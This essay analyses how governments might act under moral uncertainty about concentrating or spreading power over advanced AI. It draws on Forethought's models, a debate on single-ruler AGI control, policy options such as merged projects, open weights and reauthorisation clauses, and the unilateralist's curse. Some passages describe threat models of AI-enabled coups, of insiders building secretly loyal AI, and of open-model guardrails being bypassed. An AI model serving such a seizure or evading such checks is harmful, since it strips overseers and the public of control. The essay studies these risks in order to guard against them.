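The bargaining in a moral parliament takes place in one person's head, but real people with different moral views can bargain too if enough of them have something to offer. An official who can't tell which view is correct could therefore hedge by spreading power until somebody with the correct view probably holds some of it, without needing to know who that is. She would be aiming for what MacAskill calls a "viatopia", a world in which existential risk is very low, many moral views can flourish and many futures remain open.

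A holder of power here means anyone with a real say over how civilization uses its resources. The number of holders can differ greatly from the number of organizations that control AI. A hundred companies owned by the same ten families have only ten holders, while a single agency that answers to an electorate may have millions. Merging AI projects therefore need not reduce the number of holders.

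### Expected value and variance

If each owner has a 30% chance of using resources well, dividing the resources among a hundred owners instead of one lowers the variance but leaves the expected value unchanged. The same is true whenever the value of a future is proportional to the share of resources that goes toward the aims of the correct moral view.

Spreading power raises expected value if people with the correct moral view can get more than their proportional share, which trade may allow. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) describes a society where most people want a pleasant, familiar utopia and a minority are total utilitarians. The majority could take the Milky Way and the minority every other reachable galaxy, and each group would get nearly everything it wanted. If the majority were 90% of the population and one randomly chosen person ruled and ignored the other group,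 the expected value would be about 90% of the best possible on the majority's view and 10% on the minority's. With the trade, it would be close to 100% on both.

Groups can gain from trade when one cares more about nearby resources and another about distant ones, or when they differ in their patience or attitude to risk. Sometimes the same resources can serve two aims, as when people who value only bliss and people who value wisdom build a society with plenty of both. Groups gain much less from trade when they want as much as possible of the same thing for incompatible ends. In Forethought's example, Annie and Bob both care about worship but follow different gods, so each has less to gain from trading with the other than with Claudia, who cares about the environment.

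Bargaining also gives people a reason to make threats. If Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, she can threaten to mistreat animals unless he pays her. On a view that weighs suffering heavily, the harm from even a small share of resources spent carrying out threats could outweigh the good done with the rest. An official who gives that view much credence therefore can't treat spreading power as a safe hedge unless some institution reliably prevents threats.

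### A model with four kinds of people

Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* (2026) turns the idea of a hedge into a simple model. After AI has transformed the economy, an auction divides up the resources of space. Most holders of power are easygoing: once they have a good life in or near the Milky Way, they hardly care what happens farther out, so distant galaxies are cheap. Two rare kinds of people want those galaxies. Committed people, whom Forethought calls "bodhisattvas", have the correct values and devote most of their resources to them. Rivals want the same galaxies for an incompatible purpose, such as keeping space untouched or filling it with copies of themselves. If there are B committed holders and R rivals, all equally rich, the future achieves

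B/(R + B)

of its possible value. Without any committed holders, it achieves nothing.

Suppose that 1 person in 10,000 is committed, 1 in 10,000 is a rival, and the holders are a random sample. With 100 holders, there is about a 2% chance that any of them is committed or a rival. The two are equally likely, so the expected share is about 1%. The expected share rises with more holders because each one is another chance to include someone committed. It reaches 43% with 10,000 holders and 50% with a million. By then both kinds are almost certainly present, and adding more holders only brings the actual share closer to 50%. In general, the expected share levels off at p/(p + q), where p is the rate of committed people and q the rate of rivals.

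The model also includes destroyers, people who would wreck everything if they could. One might start a ruinous race to grab space, or set off vacuum decay, a hypothetical physical process that would destroy the universe. If one destroyer in power is enough to reduce the value of the future to zero, giving power to more people eventually does harm. The table shows the expected share with and without destroyers.

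| Holders | No destroyers | Destroyers at 1 in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 9% | 9% |
| 10,000 | 43% | 43% |
| 100,000 | 50% | 45% |
| 1,000,000 | 50% | 18% |

At these rates, the best number of holders is about 27,000, which gives an expected share of 48%. Forethought guesses that the rate of destroyers is between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100 million. Across that range, the best number moves only from about 5,500 to about 50,000, but the penalty for too many holders varies enormously. With a million holders, the expected share is practically zero at the high rate and about 50% at the low one. Forethought thinks it rather unlikely that one person could do so much damage, because the others could demand verifiable commitments before letting anyone leave the solar system.

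The share of people who are committed is even less certain. Forethought multiplies three guesses: that 0.1% to 50% of people would devote most of their resources to doing good, that 10% to 50% of those would reflect in the right way, and that 1% to 100% of those would start from the right intuitions. The product ranges from 1 in a million to 1 in 4. At 1 in 4, ten holders would very likely include a committed person, but at 1 in a million, even 10,000 holders almost certainly would not.

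The model also depends on rivals being rare. A rough guess in *Convergence and Compromise* implies that about a tenth of people would end up with desires that grow in proportion to their resources, since very rich people run out of other things to want. If so, and 1 person in 10,000 is committed, committed people's expected share is about 0.1%, and having more than a few dozen power holders hardly raises it. Forethought accepts that a few committed people achieve little in such a world, but gives a different reason for spreading power there.

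### Goods that many people value a little

People with incompatible aims may still share some weaker ones. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* describes a million people who each own a distant galaxy. Each of them values a galaxy full of copies of himself a thousand times as much as a galaxy full of happy, flourishing civilizations, and doesn't care about copies of anyone else. If they act separately, each fills his galaxy with copies of himself. If they all agree to create the happy civilizations instead, each gives up one galaxy of copies and gets a million galaxies of something he values a thousandth as much, so he is a thousand times better off by his own standards. The happy civilizations are a moral public good, meaning something people value for moral reasons no matter who provides it.

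If people value the shared good m times as much as their private one, the agreement is worthwhile for them when there are at least 1/m of them. Forethought guesses that m lies between one in a million and 1, with every power of ten equally likely. On that guess, a thousand people holding power would be enough in about half of cases, and each tenfold increase would add about a sixth of cases, up to a million people.

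An agreement to pay for a shared good can benefit every owner, but each would do better still if the others paid and he didn't. Governments usually solve this problem by taxing everyone. Forethought doubts that social pressure would get people to pay in groups larger than hundreds or thousands, and finds it surprisingly hard to design voluntary contracts that would. A person might also alter his own mind so that he no longer cared about the shared good and had no reason to pay. In one of Forethought's examples, the world has $100 trillion, held either by one ruler or in equal shares by 10 billion people. In both cases, each owner values a dollar's worth of copies 5 billion times as much as a dollar's worth of the shared good.

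| Who decides | Everyday comforts | Copies | Shared good |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ruler | $400 | Nearly $100 trillion | $0 |
| 10 billion people separately | $4 trillion | $96 trillion | $0 |
| 10 billion people together | $1 trillion | $0 | $99 trillion |

Spreading power therefore helps only if the people who hold it can act together. Millions of independent powers with no common government would do no better than a single ruler in this respect.

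The result depends on what people want. Suppose that in the same world everybody wants only $1,000 worth of private luxuries. Ten billion people would spend $10 trillion on themselves before they turned to the shared good, while a sole ruler would spend only $1,000. Many people today seem to give away a fixed fraction of their income however much good a charity can do with it. If that habit persisted, the number of people holding power would make no difference. A coalition might also agree on something worthless or bad, such as leaving most of space empty or punishing wrongdoers excessively. It might also include only part of humanity. Someone who values his nation's glory a hundred times as much as a good that everyone shares gains more from joining a billion compatriots than from joining 10 billion people.

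Forethought also describes how a sole ruler might come to fund shared goods. On some theories of rational choice, a person's decision is evidence about what similar minds elsewhere in a vast universe will decide. A ruler who accepts this can treat his own spending on a widely shared good as evidence that those minds will spend on it too, which gives him the same reason to contribute that a member of a huge coalition would have. It would be rash to count on a dictator reasoning this way.

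### Reflection among equals

People who share power may also improve one another's values. Someone who seizes power alone may hear only from people and AIs that depend on him, whereas equals can contradict one another. Forethought thinks that most of this benefit comes from going from one holder to between ten and a hundred, or from one like-minded group to several, and that it disappears if each holder listens only to his own flatterers.

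Someone who holds power and has unusual values can also use AI to develop the best case for those values, then try to persuade the other holders. Nguyen and Bailey (2025), in their outline of *Moral Diversity and the Division of Moral Labor*, suggest that ordinary society already benefits from such differences, for example between people who fight for justice and people who are kind and empathetic. The blog post *The Intrinsic Value of Diversity* (2026) summarises their argument that most unusual moral visions are mistaken but a few, such as that of the first abolitionists, turn out to be real advances. The abolitionists succeeded without being rulers, so their example supports free debate more directly than any particular number of people in power. *The Advantages of Moral Diversity* (2009) warns that unchecked diversity can lead to chaos and conflict, which communities limit by agreeing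 on general principles.

Forethought estimates that having champions for particular value systems helps only until about 10,000 people hold power. In a group that large, at least one person would probably be curious enough to have AIs build the strongest version of every known value system, which would make the champions unnecessary.

### An estimate of 10,000 to a million

Forethought concludes from all of these models that the best number of holders is between about 10,000 and a million. It expects the true figure to be higher, because the models leave out the unfairness of extreme concentration, the illegitimacy of coups and the kind of people who carry them out. It also warns that the numbers depend heavily on guesses such as the rate of committed people.

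The models also assume that power holders differ from each other as much as people picked at random, which is least realistic for small groups. Employees of one AI company who seized power together would probably share a background and many values. If 10,000 similar people were only as varied as 100 random ones, the expected share in the earlier table would fall from 43% to 1%.

The practical advice depends less on the exact numbers. A coup by ten people would lose nearly all the benefit of spreading power, while concentrating wealth among a million fairly varied shareholders might lose little. Forethought concludes that preventing coups by small groups is more important than preventing milder forms of concentration.

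### The case for one secure ruler

*How risky would it be to make powerful AI obey one or a few people?* (2026) is a LessWrong debate between Seth Herd and a writer who uses the name cousin_it. Herd argues for the opposite conclusion, that the fewer people who first control artificial general intelligence, the safer everyone will be.

Herd accepts that cruelty and power have gone together in history, but he blames the competition for power. Past rulers could never be sure of keeping their power or even their lives, and flatterers misled them. Herd argues that a ruler with a loyal superintelligence would have no rivals to fear, could learn the truth by asking it, and could be generous while giving up almost nothing. He thinks most people wish others more good than harm and tend to become better in safe circumstances, so a ruler with centuries to think would probably improve. Herd puts the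 chance of a good or very good outcome under a single ruler at 90–99% and the risk of a terrible one at 1–10%, but stresses that these are very uncertain guesses.

Herd also argues that widely held AI would be unstable once it could improve itself or invent new weapons. In *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* (2024), he compares the situation to a prisoner's dilemma with many players and only one round, in which whoever attacks first probably wins, which gives the most vicious holder the advantage. Preventing such an attack would take surveillance so thorough that it would concentrate power again. Herd doesn't apply this argument to weaker systems, and he thinks spreading near-term AI widely might well help.

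In the running example, an eighth of the permanent regimes under Concentrate are cruel, slightly more than the top of Herd's range. Using his guesses instead, with Diffuse unchanged, would increase Concentrate's lead on the survival view. On the suffering view, Concentrate would overtake Diffuse if fewer than about 2.3% of its permanent regimes were cruel. That threshold is within Herd's range, so the better option on this view depends on which of his guesses is used. On the self-rule view, Diffuse would still lead by 62.2 to 44.5 even if none of Concentrate's permanent regimes were cruel.

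### Who would rule, and whether they would reflect

Herd guesses that people who are sadistic towards most others make up less than 1% of humanity, and he agrees that malevolent people are overrepresented in positions of power. The chance of a malevolent ruler depends heavily on how overrepresented they are. If 1% of people are malevolent and each is ten times as likely as a non-malevolent person to gain sole control, the chance is 10/(10 + 99), or about 9%. If each is a hundred times as likely, it is about 50%.

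Herd replies that people often gain power because others trust them. This is true when a leader needs many willing helpers, but AI could remove that need. According to Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups*, the people most likely to seize power are the leaders of frontier AI projects, heads of state and military officials, and an AI workforce could be loyal to them alone. Scruples may also keep better people from taking power. Herd concedes that good people might decline to take over even if they could do it without bloodshed, though he expects their AI to persuade them that refusing would be worse.

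One reader of the debate doubts that a ruler who could have any pleasure on request would reflect at all, because moral progress often comes from hardship and he would rarely choose discomfort. The reader compares him to a three-year-old who gets whatever he asks for and never matures unless he asks to, and doubts that such a child would become wise. Even with unlimited time, the ruler might never reflect, because he might first close off reflection for good, for example by altering his own mind or ordering his AI never to question him. If each year he has a 1% chance of starting to reflect seriously and a 3% chance of closing off reflection, his chance of ever reflecting seriously is only 25%, however long he lives.

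*Convergence and Compromise* gives reasons to think that many people would choose not to act on the views they would reach after long ethical reflection. A man buying his partner a birthday present may suspect that such reflection would lead him to spend the money differently, and still buy the present. Politicians usually pick advisers who share their outlook. Wealth alone doesn't seem to make people very generous. Billionaires own about $16 trillion, which would earn $800 billion a year at a 5% return, and they give away about $50 billion a year, or 6% of that return.

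Herd replies, without relying on reflection, that a ruler who wished people only slightly more good than harm could tell his AI to make their lives better. Even 1% of a vastly larger economy would give them more than anyone has ever had. This is the most persuasive part of his case, but it supports a modest conclusion. A population that lives well on 1% of all resources is roughly the tolerable regime, which scores 80 on the survival view but is worth almost nothing in Forethought's model if the ruler spends the other 99% on monuments to himself. The ruler's goodwill may not extend to everyone, either. As cousin_it points out, a ruler rich enough to keep favourite creatures could design new ones he liked better than humans.

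### What history can show

cousin_it's best example is Leopold II, who treated Belgians well and the Congolese horribly at the same time. Since he was the same man in both places, his character can't explain the difference, and cousin_it attributes it to how much more power he had over the Congolese. He also had an economic motive to exploit them, which a ruler with advanced AI would lack. cousin_it grants this and turns to Native Americans, whose labour the early United States didn't need. Settlers did want their land, however, and it is hard to say whether a ruler with the whole solar system at his disposal would covet anything that ordinary people have.

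Herd thinks such cases are weak evidence about how a fully secure ruler would behave, because none has ever existed. That is a fair point, but it also means nobody has seen secure power improve anyone, and some of the closest evidence is against him. Caplan thinks totalitarian rulers used most of their brutality to remake society, not to stay in power. If insecurity were the main cause of cruelty, we would expect the reverse. Herd could answer that those rulers were badly informed, and that an honest AI would have warned them their plans would fail. But a ruler who thinks a new kind of society is worth millions of deaths isn't making only a factual mistake. cousin_it also doubts that rulers would accept honest advisers, and cites the US government's demand that Anthropic's AI not restrict what the government does.

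cousin_it's example in favour of spreading power is India, where famines killed many millions under British rule and, he says, stopped with independence. Independence made one government answerable to its own people. It is therefore better evidence for having many holders under a common government than for giving everyone a powerful AI of their own.

### Whether widely held AI would be stable

The dispute over stability is mostly about weapons. cousin_it argues that threatening the whole world keeps getting harder, because defences improve too. If someone makes a virus in a basement, somebody else's AI can design the cure, and police drones can shoot down an assassin's drone. Herd answers that an attacker needs only one kind of conflict in which offence is stronger. If ten kinds of weapon each independently had a 95% chance of favouring defenders, the chance that all ten did would be only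 about 60%. Both sides are mostly guessing at these odds, since most of the weapons don't exist.

In the terms of Forethought's model, Herd thinks a single destroyer could succeed. That alone doesn't make one ruler the best choice, because the model gives no value to a future without committed holders, and a single random holder is almost never committed. Someone who finds the survival view plausible should change that assumption. If such a future is worth half of the best one, and committed holders can raise it from there, then with destroyers at 1 in a million, the expected value is 50% with one holder and about 71% with 10,000. With destroyers at 1 in 10,000, it is still 50% with one holder but about 26% with 10,000. An official therefore needs some idea of both how common destroyers are and how good the future would be under an ordinary ruler.

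Although they are debating, both writers would rather that nobody built such powerful AI yet, or that it acted on good values instead of obeying particular people. Herd came to see their main points as compatible, because it is dangerous both to put an elite in charge and to give everyone an AI capable of taking over the world. He also thinks a small cooperative group would be safer than one ruler, and a group under democratic direction would be much better.

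Thousands or millions of people could in principle share authority over a few closely guarded systems, which would avoid both dangers. But the people who run the systems day to day would have the best opportunity to seize them. If they succeeded, only a handful of people would hold power, and the others might be unable to take it back.

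## Policies between a single controller and open access

Share, the middle option in the running example, means a few projects under outside checks, which governments could arrange in very different ways. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a self-described rough research note, compares merging all Western development of artificial general intelligence into one project with keeping several competing projects. It looks at how a merger would affect racing, information security and the concentration of power. The direction of the effect is clear only for the concentration of power.

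### One Western project or several

A merger would give Western developers less reason to race one another. The gain may be modest, because teams inside one project can still compete, and a government could slow a race between separate companies by regulating them. Rivals also do some good when they look for flaws in one another's systems or publish safety research to seem more responsible.

Merging US AI projects could help or hurt the United States in its race with China. Pooling Western computing power should speed up the work, and a longer lead would let the United States slow down at the dangerous stage between human-level and far superhuman AI. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the US leads by 12 months and a merger adds 6. It could spend up to 18 months on safety before China drew level. But if China merged its own projects in response and gained 8 months, the lead would shrink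 to 10. Bureaucracy might also slow the merged project, and China might obstruct it, for example by blockading Taiwan. A government that had merged its companies to beat China might find it politically hard to pause, however long its lead.

The effect of a merger on information security is just as unclear. A single project has fewer security systems for thieves to break, and the government would probably help protect it. But it is also a more valuable target, so it would attract stronger and earlier attacks. If three projects each had an independent 10% chance of having their model weights stolen, the chance of at least one theft would be about 27%. A merged project would be safer only if its own chance of theft, under heavier attack, stayed below that. Forethought expects a merger to protect better against minor thieves than against China, which has great resources and would have the strongest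 motive to steal the weights.

A single project would concentrate power further, though nobody knows by how much. It would have no competitor with the skill and motive to expose misconduct, so insiders could more easily build an AI secretly loyal to them. It would have less reason to sell its best systems, which would leave everyone else weaker. It would also be closer to the government, because a president can follow one project more closely than five.

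Forethought's best guess is that merging AI projects into one would be "probably net bad" because it would concentrate control, though it stresses that this guess is very uncertain. It has not modelled the trade-off, and it puts the risk from misaligned AI below 10%, which is lower than many people's estimates. Someone who put that risk at 30%, and thought a merger would remove a third of it, could accept most of Forethought's note and still favour merging. The note's most useful claim is that the difference between good and bad versions of either arrangement is larger than the difference between having one project and having several. For example, a monopoly run by a president's friends is very different from an accountable project that must sell access to its models.

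### The case for an enforcer

The strongest argument for concentration is that widely available AI might be able to design a weapon that is cheap to make and hard to defend against. A common example is mirror life, organisms built from mirror-image versions of the molecules of ordinary life, which immune systems might fail to recognise. A government that didn't want to restrict the AI would have to stop such a weapon in some other way.

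A society that allows wide access to AI could strengthen its defences against attack, but they would have to be in place before the AI spread, and, as Herd argues, an attacker needs only one weapon that defeats them. It could also threaten to retaliate, but deterrence has worked for nuclear weapons partly because few states have them, and threats do not deter people who want to die. It could control the ingredients for weapons, as governments already do with fissile material, but policing every laboratory on Earth might take more surveillance than policing AI.

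According to one argument, someone must be able to find and stop unapproved training of powerful models. This would get harder as training costs fell. If the cost of training a given model halved every year, one that costs $10 billion today would cost about $10 million in ten years, and thousands of organisations could afford it. A government can lift restrictions on a model later, but it cannot recover weights it has allowed to be released.

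This is a good argument for having an enforcer, but it doesn't show that the enforcer should also own the best AI. Several states could share the power to inspect data centres, and a legislature could decide what the enforcers' systems may do. But inspection might not be enough against a determined rival state, and whoever could shut down that state's data centres by force would already have much of the power that critics of concentration fear.

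### Five policies and the outcomes they favour

The table gives a rough judgment of how five kinds of policy would shift the chances of the five outcomes, relative to lightly regulated competition between a few companies.

| Policy | Makes likelier | Makes less likely | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One project with legal checks | Both kinds of permanent regime | Disorder, and extinction through misuse | Proposal |
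| Several regulated projects with outside evaluators | A good open future, if the rules work | Disorder, and extinction through careless racing | Voluntary in the US, with binding bills proposed |
| An international body | A tolerable permanent regime, if the body gains force of its own | Disorder, and extinction through racing | Proposal |
| Staged access to dangerous capabilities | A lasting advantage for the first users, if stages last too long | Disorder in the short run | Voluntary, company by company |
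| Open release of weights | Disorder, and extinction through misuse | Both kinds of permanent regime, at least at first | Practised by some developers |

#### One project with legal checks

Forethought sketches a project with deliberately few powers. It could do only safety testing and the first, most expensive stage of training. It would have to share near-frontier models with private companies, which would adapt them and sell access. The law could also bar it from buying advertising, investing in media companies or lobbying politicians.

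These limits would help most against a slow growth of influence and less against insiders who had already decided to take over. The project could also concentrate the risk of misalignment in one system, so its effect on extinction risk depends on whether misuse or misalignment is the greater danger.

#### Several regulated projects

The American arrangements of late 2026 leave the AI companies separate. On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes it as a single page of voluntary commitments. Each company promises to control its models during training and use, have an internal team check the controls, hire an external auditor and have an independent committee of its board conduct a review. A presidential order in June had already set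 up a voluntary scheme for the government to examine frontier models before release.

The accord has no formal enforcement mechanism and doesn't appear to cover the wider industry, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that on 3 December the companies agreed to form the internal teams and hire the auditors by the end of the month, and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. The board committees "will aim" to meet by the same January date. So two months after the signing, the main checks were not yet in place. Each company also chooses its own auditor, which gives the auditor a reason to be lenient in order to keep the client.

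Members of Congress have proposed binding rules. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill that would require independent audits and incident reporting. It would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development or use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to be able to shut down their systems and let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown after certain catastrophes.

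Such powers would reduce the risk of extinction and disorder without giving an official control of the AI itself. They could still concentrate power if a president used them to shut down every company except a friendly one. Heavy rules might also drive out small developers. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, has warned against letting companies use safety concerns to lobby for rules that protect them from competitors.

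None of these bills is close to becoming law against the president's wishes. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) counts at least 259 Democrats in the new House and 56 in the Senate. An AI bill needs 60 Senate votes to overcome a filibuster, and 67 Senate votes and 290 House votes to override a veto, as the podcast host Rob Wiblin explains in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*. Even with every Democrat in favour, an override would need 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering giving the accord legal force, so the White House may also act itself.

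#### An international body

An international body could inspect large data centres, license the biggest training runs or enforce a cap on computing power. If it only inspected, it would make a race less likely without giving anyone a new weapon. If it owned the most capable AI, or could destroy any data centre it chose, it would be close to the world government that Caplan feared.

An agreement needs both the United States and China, but Wiblin mentions a treaty between them only as something the US might one day want. He thinks stricter controls on chip exports would strengthen the American negotiating position. The controls might also persuade China that the US wants to win the race rather than end it.

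#### Staged access

OpenAI's restricted release of GPT-6 Cyber gives defenders a few months before open models catch up. That helps against disorder if defenders use the time and nobody steals the model first. Wiblin thinks it is entirely possible that the Chinese government is already stealing weights from American companies. If it is, a staged release keeps a capability from ordinary criminals, but a rival state has it from the start.

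Staged access also gives the first users an advantage, and at present the developer decides who they are. Forethought suggests rules to stop the leader from withholding its models for too long. A government could require the leading company to sell cheap access to models close to its best. It could also make the company sell competitors the weights of any model trained with a tenth of the effective computing power of its best one. In Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's model of the race, this would shorten the lag between the leader and the next system, making a lone winner less likely.

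Rules that give rivals access to AI models can conflict with rules that keep those models from terrorists, because a rival may need the same model for its defence that a terrorist wants for an attack. A government could partly reconcile them by selling weights only to a few companies with strong security, while the public used the model through a service that the developer could switch off.

#### Open release of weights

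The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI*, a set of fictional scenarios for policymakers, treats open models both as a protection against concentrated power and as a source of misuse. In one story, a company publishes a capable model but withholds the software that makes it a reliable agent, and adds guardrails meant to survive retraining. A research group gets past the guardrails within months. Versions without any safeguards lead to a wave of automated hacking, and governments respond by banning open publication of the largest models. In another story, a crisis over faked videos leads the US to restrict open models, and a few companies come to dominate the market.

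These stories illustrate a plausible risk, though they are not evidence that either thing will happen. If an open release goes badly enough, the public may demand the concentration that the release was supposed to prevent. Open release is much easier to justify for models that add little to what criminals can already do, and it may be safe to release a stronger model once defenders can counter its misuse.

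### When checks fail after power has been gained

Forethought has not seen a convincing explanation of what would stop a centralised project from ignoring the checks on it once it had enormous power. A monopoly that sells access because the law requires it can stop if it gains control of the people who enforce the law, while a company that sells access because its competitors do will continue as long as they exist.

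Adding more checks helps only if they don't all fail together. Suppose a court, an outside auditor and a legislature each have an independent 10% chance of failing. The chance that all three fail is then 0.1%. If there is also a 5% chance of a single event that disables all of them, such as a coup backed by AI-controlled police, the chance that all three fail rises to about 5.1%, and adding a fourth check vulnerable to the same event would hardly lower it.

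What the project does not control therefore matters. An auditor can report only what the project lets her see, and a judge depends on others to carry out his orders. A rival company with a model nearly as good can compete with the project, and an independent electricity operator can cut off its power. But the same independence makes the rival and the operator harder to control, and each adds some risk of disorder.

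The policies also differ in what people can do after a failure. If one of several companies deceives its auditor, the government and the other companies can still respond. If a sole project defeats its checks, there may be nobody left to respond. People willing to seize power are also more likely than others to rule cruelly. In the running example, an official with 80% credence in the survival view and 20% in the self-rule view would stop preferring Share if she learned of an extra 4% chance of such a seizure, assuming every seizure led to a permanent regime and a quarter of those regimes were cruel.

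### Keeping choices reversible

If nobody knows which arrangement is best, governments can try to avoid making any arrangement permanent. *Beyond Existential Risk* suggests three ways to do this. Major laws and treaties, especially those on digital minds and space, could include reauthorisation clauses, under which they lapse unless governments renew them. Governments could agree to a temporary ban on settling or claiming territory in space. They could also delay AGI through international regulation or caps on computing power, so that people have more time to think before the choices become permanent.

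A small model shows when a reauthorisation clause is worth having. Suppose an official thinks that a new institution has a 60% chance of being good, with a long-run value of 100, and a 40% chance of being worthless. Going back to the old system is worth 50. Adopting the institution permanently has an expected value of 60. With a clause, a later review decides whether to keep it. If the review judges correctly with probability a, the expected value is

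0.6 × (50 + 50a) + 0.4 × 50a = 30 + 50a.

If the reviewers are right 80% of the time, the expected value is 70, which is 10 points higher than for a permanent institution. If they are right 50% of the time, it is 55, which is 5 points lower. The clause is therefore worth having only if the reviewers know more than the founders did. If the institution can control its own review, it will always win renewal, and the clause will only make people feel safer than they are.

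A temporary ban on space claims seems to sacrifice little, since on Bostrom's figures a few decades of delay would waste almost none of the galaxies' resources. Governments may find the ban easiest to accept now, while nobody has much to give up. But without enforcement, the least scrupulous power could gain by ignoring the ban and keeping what it took.

Supporters of most moral views benefit from reversibility because they can still win the argument later. A total utilitarian could still correct a regime that wastes most of the future, and a believer in self-rule values the power to change course for its own sake. People who give priority to suffering would want the power to close a digital factory farm. Reversibility matters less to someone who counts only existing people, because many of the mistakes it would let us correct would harm people not yet born.

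A rule that every arrangement must come up for renewal may leave someone who is confident in her values worse off. If a country has just banned torture, she would want the ban to be as hard to repeal as possible, but the rule gives supporters of torture another chance to overturn it. This suggests making bad arrangements easy to leave without making every protection temporary. People who disagree about which arrangements are bad will still have to argue about which ones should be easy to leave.

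#### When delay is the risk

Delaying AGI is the most ambitious of these measures and the one most likely to backfire. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, would pause advanced AI development in the US until a federal agency existed to protect the public. Because the pause has a condition for ending, it is easier to defend than an open-ended one. But if other countries continued development, the US would lose some of its lead, and a less careful developer might build the first AGI.

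Even a worldwide pause has drawbacks. If the risk of extinction from causes that advanced AI could help to prevent, such as engineered diseases, is 0.2% a year, a ten-year pause lowers the chance of survival by about two percentage points. The pause is worthwhile only if the extra time reduces the risk from AGI by more than that. People who give moral weight only to those alive today would also count the patients who die waiting for better medicine, so they would prefer a shorter pause.

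A long pause also needs an enforcer. As training becomes cheaper, inspectors must watch more people, and Caplan's remark that temporary repression tends to stay applies to this monitoring too. A government that introduced surveillance to keep its options open could end up with it permanently.

### Hedging and robustness

Hedging means choosing an option that is neither best nor terrible on any credible view. A robust measure improves things on every credible view. Share is a hedge, because each of the three views in the running example ranks some other option higher. A policy that shifted one percentage point of probability from cruel regimes to a good open future, with everything else unchanged, would be robust, because it would score higher on all three.

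Moral uncertainty matters much less for a robust measure, since an official can see that it is an improvement without credences or an exchange rate between theories. She can adopt it before the arguments about normalisation and bargaining are settled. She still needs to get the facts right, and she may have to choose between two robust measures if she can't afford both.

Few measures are robust in the strict sense of helping on every moral view. Forethought suggests research on information security and reliable ways to stop anyone from building secret loyalties into AI, which it thinks would help whether there is one project or several. Checking for secret loyalties comes close, because a hidden coup would be good on hardly any moral view. Better security is more doubtful because, although it keeps weapons from terrorists, it also protects the lead of whoever is ahead and so could make a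 lone winner more likely. Even preventing extinction isn't strictly robust, since the suffering view in the example ranks extinction slightly above a good open future. In practice, an official should probably call a measure robust if it helps on nearly all the views she takes seriously and does very little harm on the rest.

### Who may decide for everyone

All the methods for handling moral uncertainty start from someone's credences, but none includes a rule for choosing whose. This matters less for a personal choice, such as what to eat for dinner, than when a company publishes a model's weights or a state seizes a decisive lead in AI, because billions of people live with the result. The actor most convinced that such a step is right is also the most likely to take it.

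Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, describe a problem that arises even when everyone means well. Several people can each take some step without the others' consent, and each estimates its value for the common good, some too high and others too low. If each acts on her own estimate, the step happens whenever the most optimistic person thinks it worthwhile, and that person's estimate is usually too high.

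In their model, each person's estimate is the true value plus a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. If the true value is −1, the step is harmful, but each person has about a 16% chance of thinking it good. If N people act separately, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − 0.84ᴺ. The table compares this with a majority vote.

| People able to act | Chance of the harmful step if each acts alone | Chance under a majority vote |
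|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 16% |
| 5 | 58% | 3% |
| 15 | 93% | 0.1% |

A single developer can publish the weights of a dangerous model, and nobody can undo the release. Adding more developers at the frontier therefore makes a mistaken release more likely, even if all of them are careful and public-spirited.

The curse also works in reverse when anyone can block a step. If five states must all approve a treaty whose true value is +1, the same arithmetic gives a 58% chance that at least one will wrongly reject it. Bostrom and colleagues cite the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a resolution. An international AI body with vetoes would therefore tend to do too little, and a reauthorisation clause that required unanimous renewal would let good institutions lapse. Majority voting would avoid this, but a great power may refuse to join a body that can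 outvote it.

#### How to lift the curse

Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity for cases where any one of several people can act alone. Under this principle, each person should become less willing to do so, by enough to cancel the bias toward action. They can share their evidence, or defer to a law, an institution or a majority vote even if they still disagree. They can also require a higher estimate of the action's value before acting. In one version of the model, the best threshold for that estimate rises from zero for a single person to 0.54 for two and 1 for four.

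*Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* explains why a perfectly rational person would raise her threshold for acting without being told. Her decision matters only if nobody else acts, and in that case the others have probably judged the step harmful, which is evidence that she is mistaken. In one example, 15 people must each decide whether to publish a paper that is equally likely to be useful or harmful, and each has a private impression that is right 75% of the time. If they all act on their impressions, a harmful paper appears about 99% of the time. In the rational equilibrium, someone with a favourable impression publishes only about 15% of the time. A harmful paper still appears about 43% of the time, and a useful one stays unpublished about 18% of the time. A majority vote works far better than this individual caution, with each mistake happening less than 2% of the time.

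History seems to count against the principle. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which showed how badly the Vietnam War was going, although most colleagues with the same access would presumably have voted against leaking them. Bostrom and colleagues concede that many advances began with people who defied their contemporaries. They respond that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that past societies may have been so deferential that a bias towards acting alone did them good. The essay *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* treats the same record as a reason to reject their conclusion.

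A mistake with AI could do more harm than a mistake in most of these examples. A government can respond to a leaked document, and a bad theory loses its followers in time, but publishing a weapon design or installing a permanent ruler cannot be undone. The principle of conformity therefore seems most convincing for the few irreversible actions. There is little reason to extend it to ordinary dissent, which a society needs when it is uncertain about morality.

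#### Who gets a vote

A vote among those able to act would be easy to organise, since a handful of companies and states control frontier AI. It would also leave out groups that could have built such systems but chose not to because they thought them dangerous, which would bias the result. Bostrom and colleagues consider giving a vote to everyone the decision affects, and also see a case for excluding a state that intends to ignore the result. They leave both questions open.

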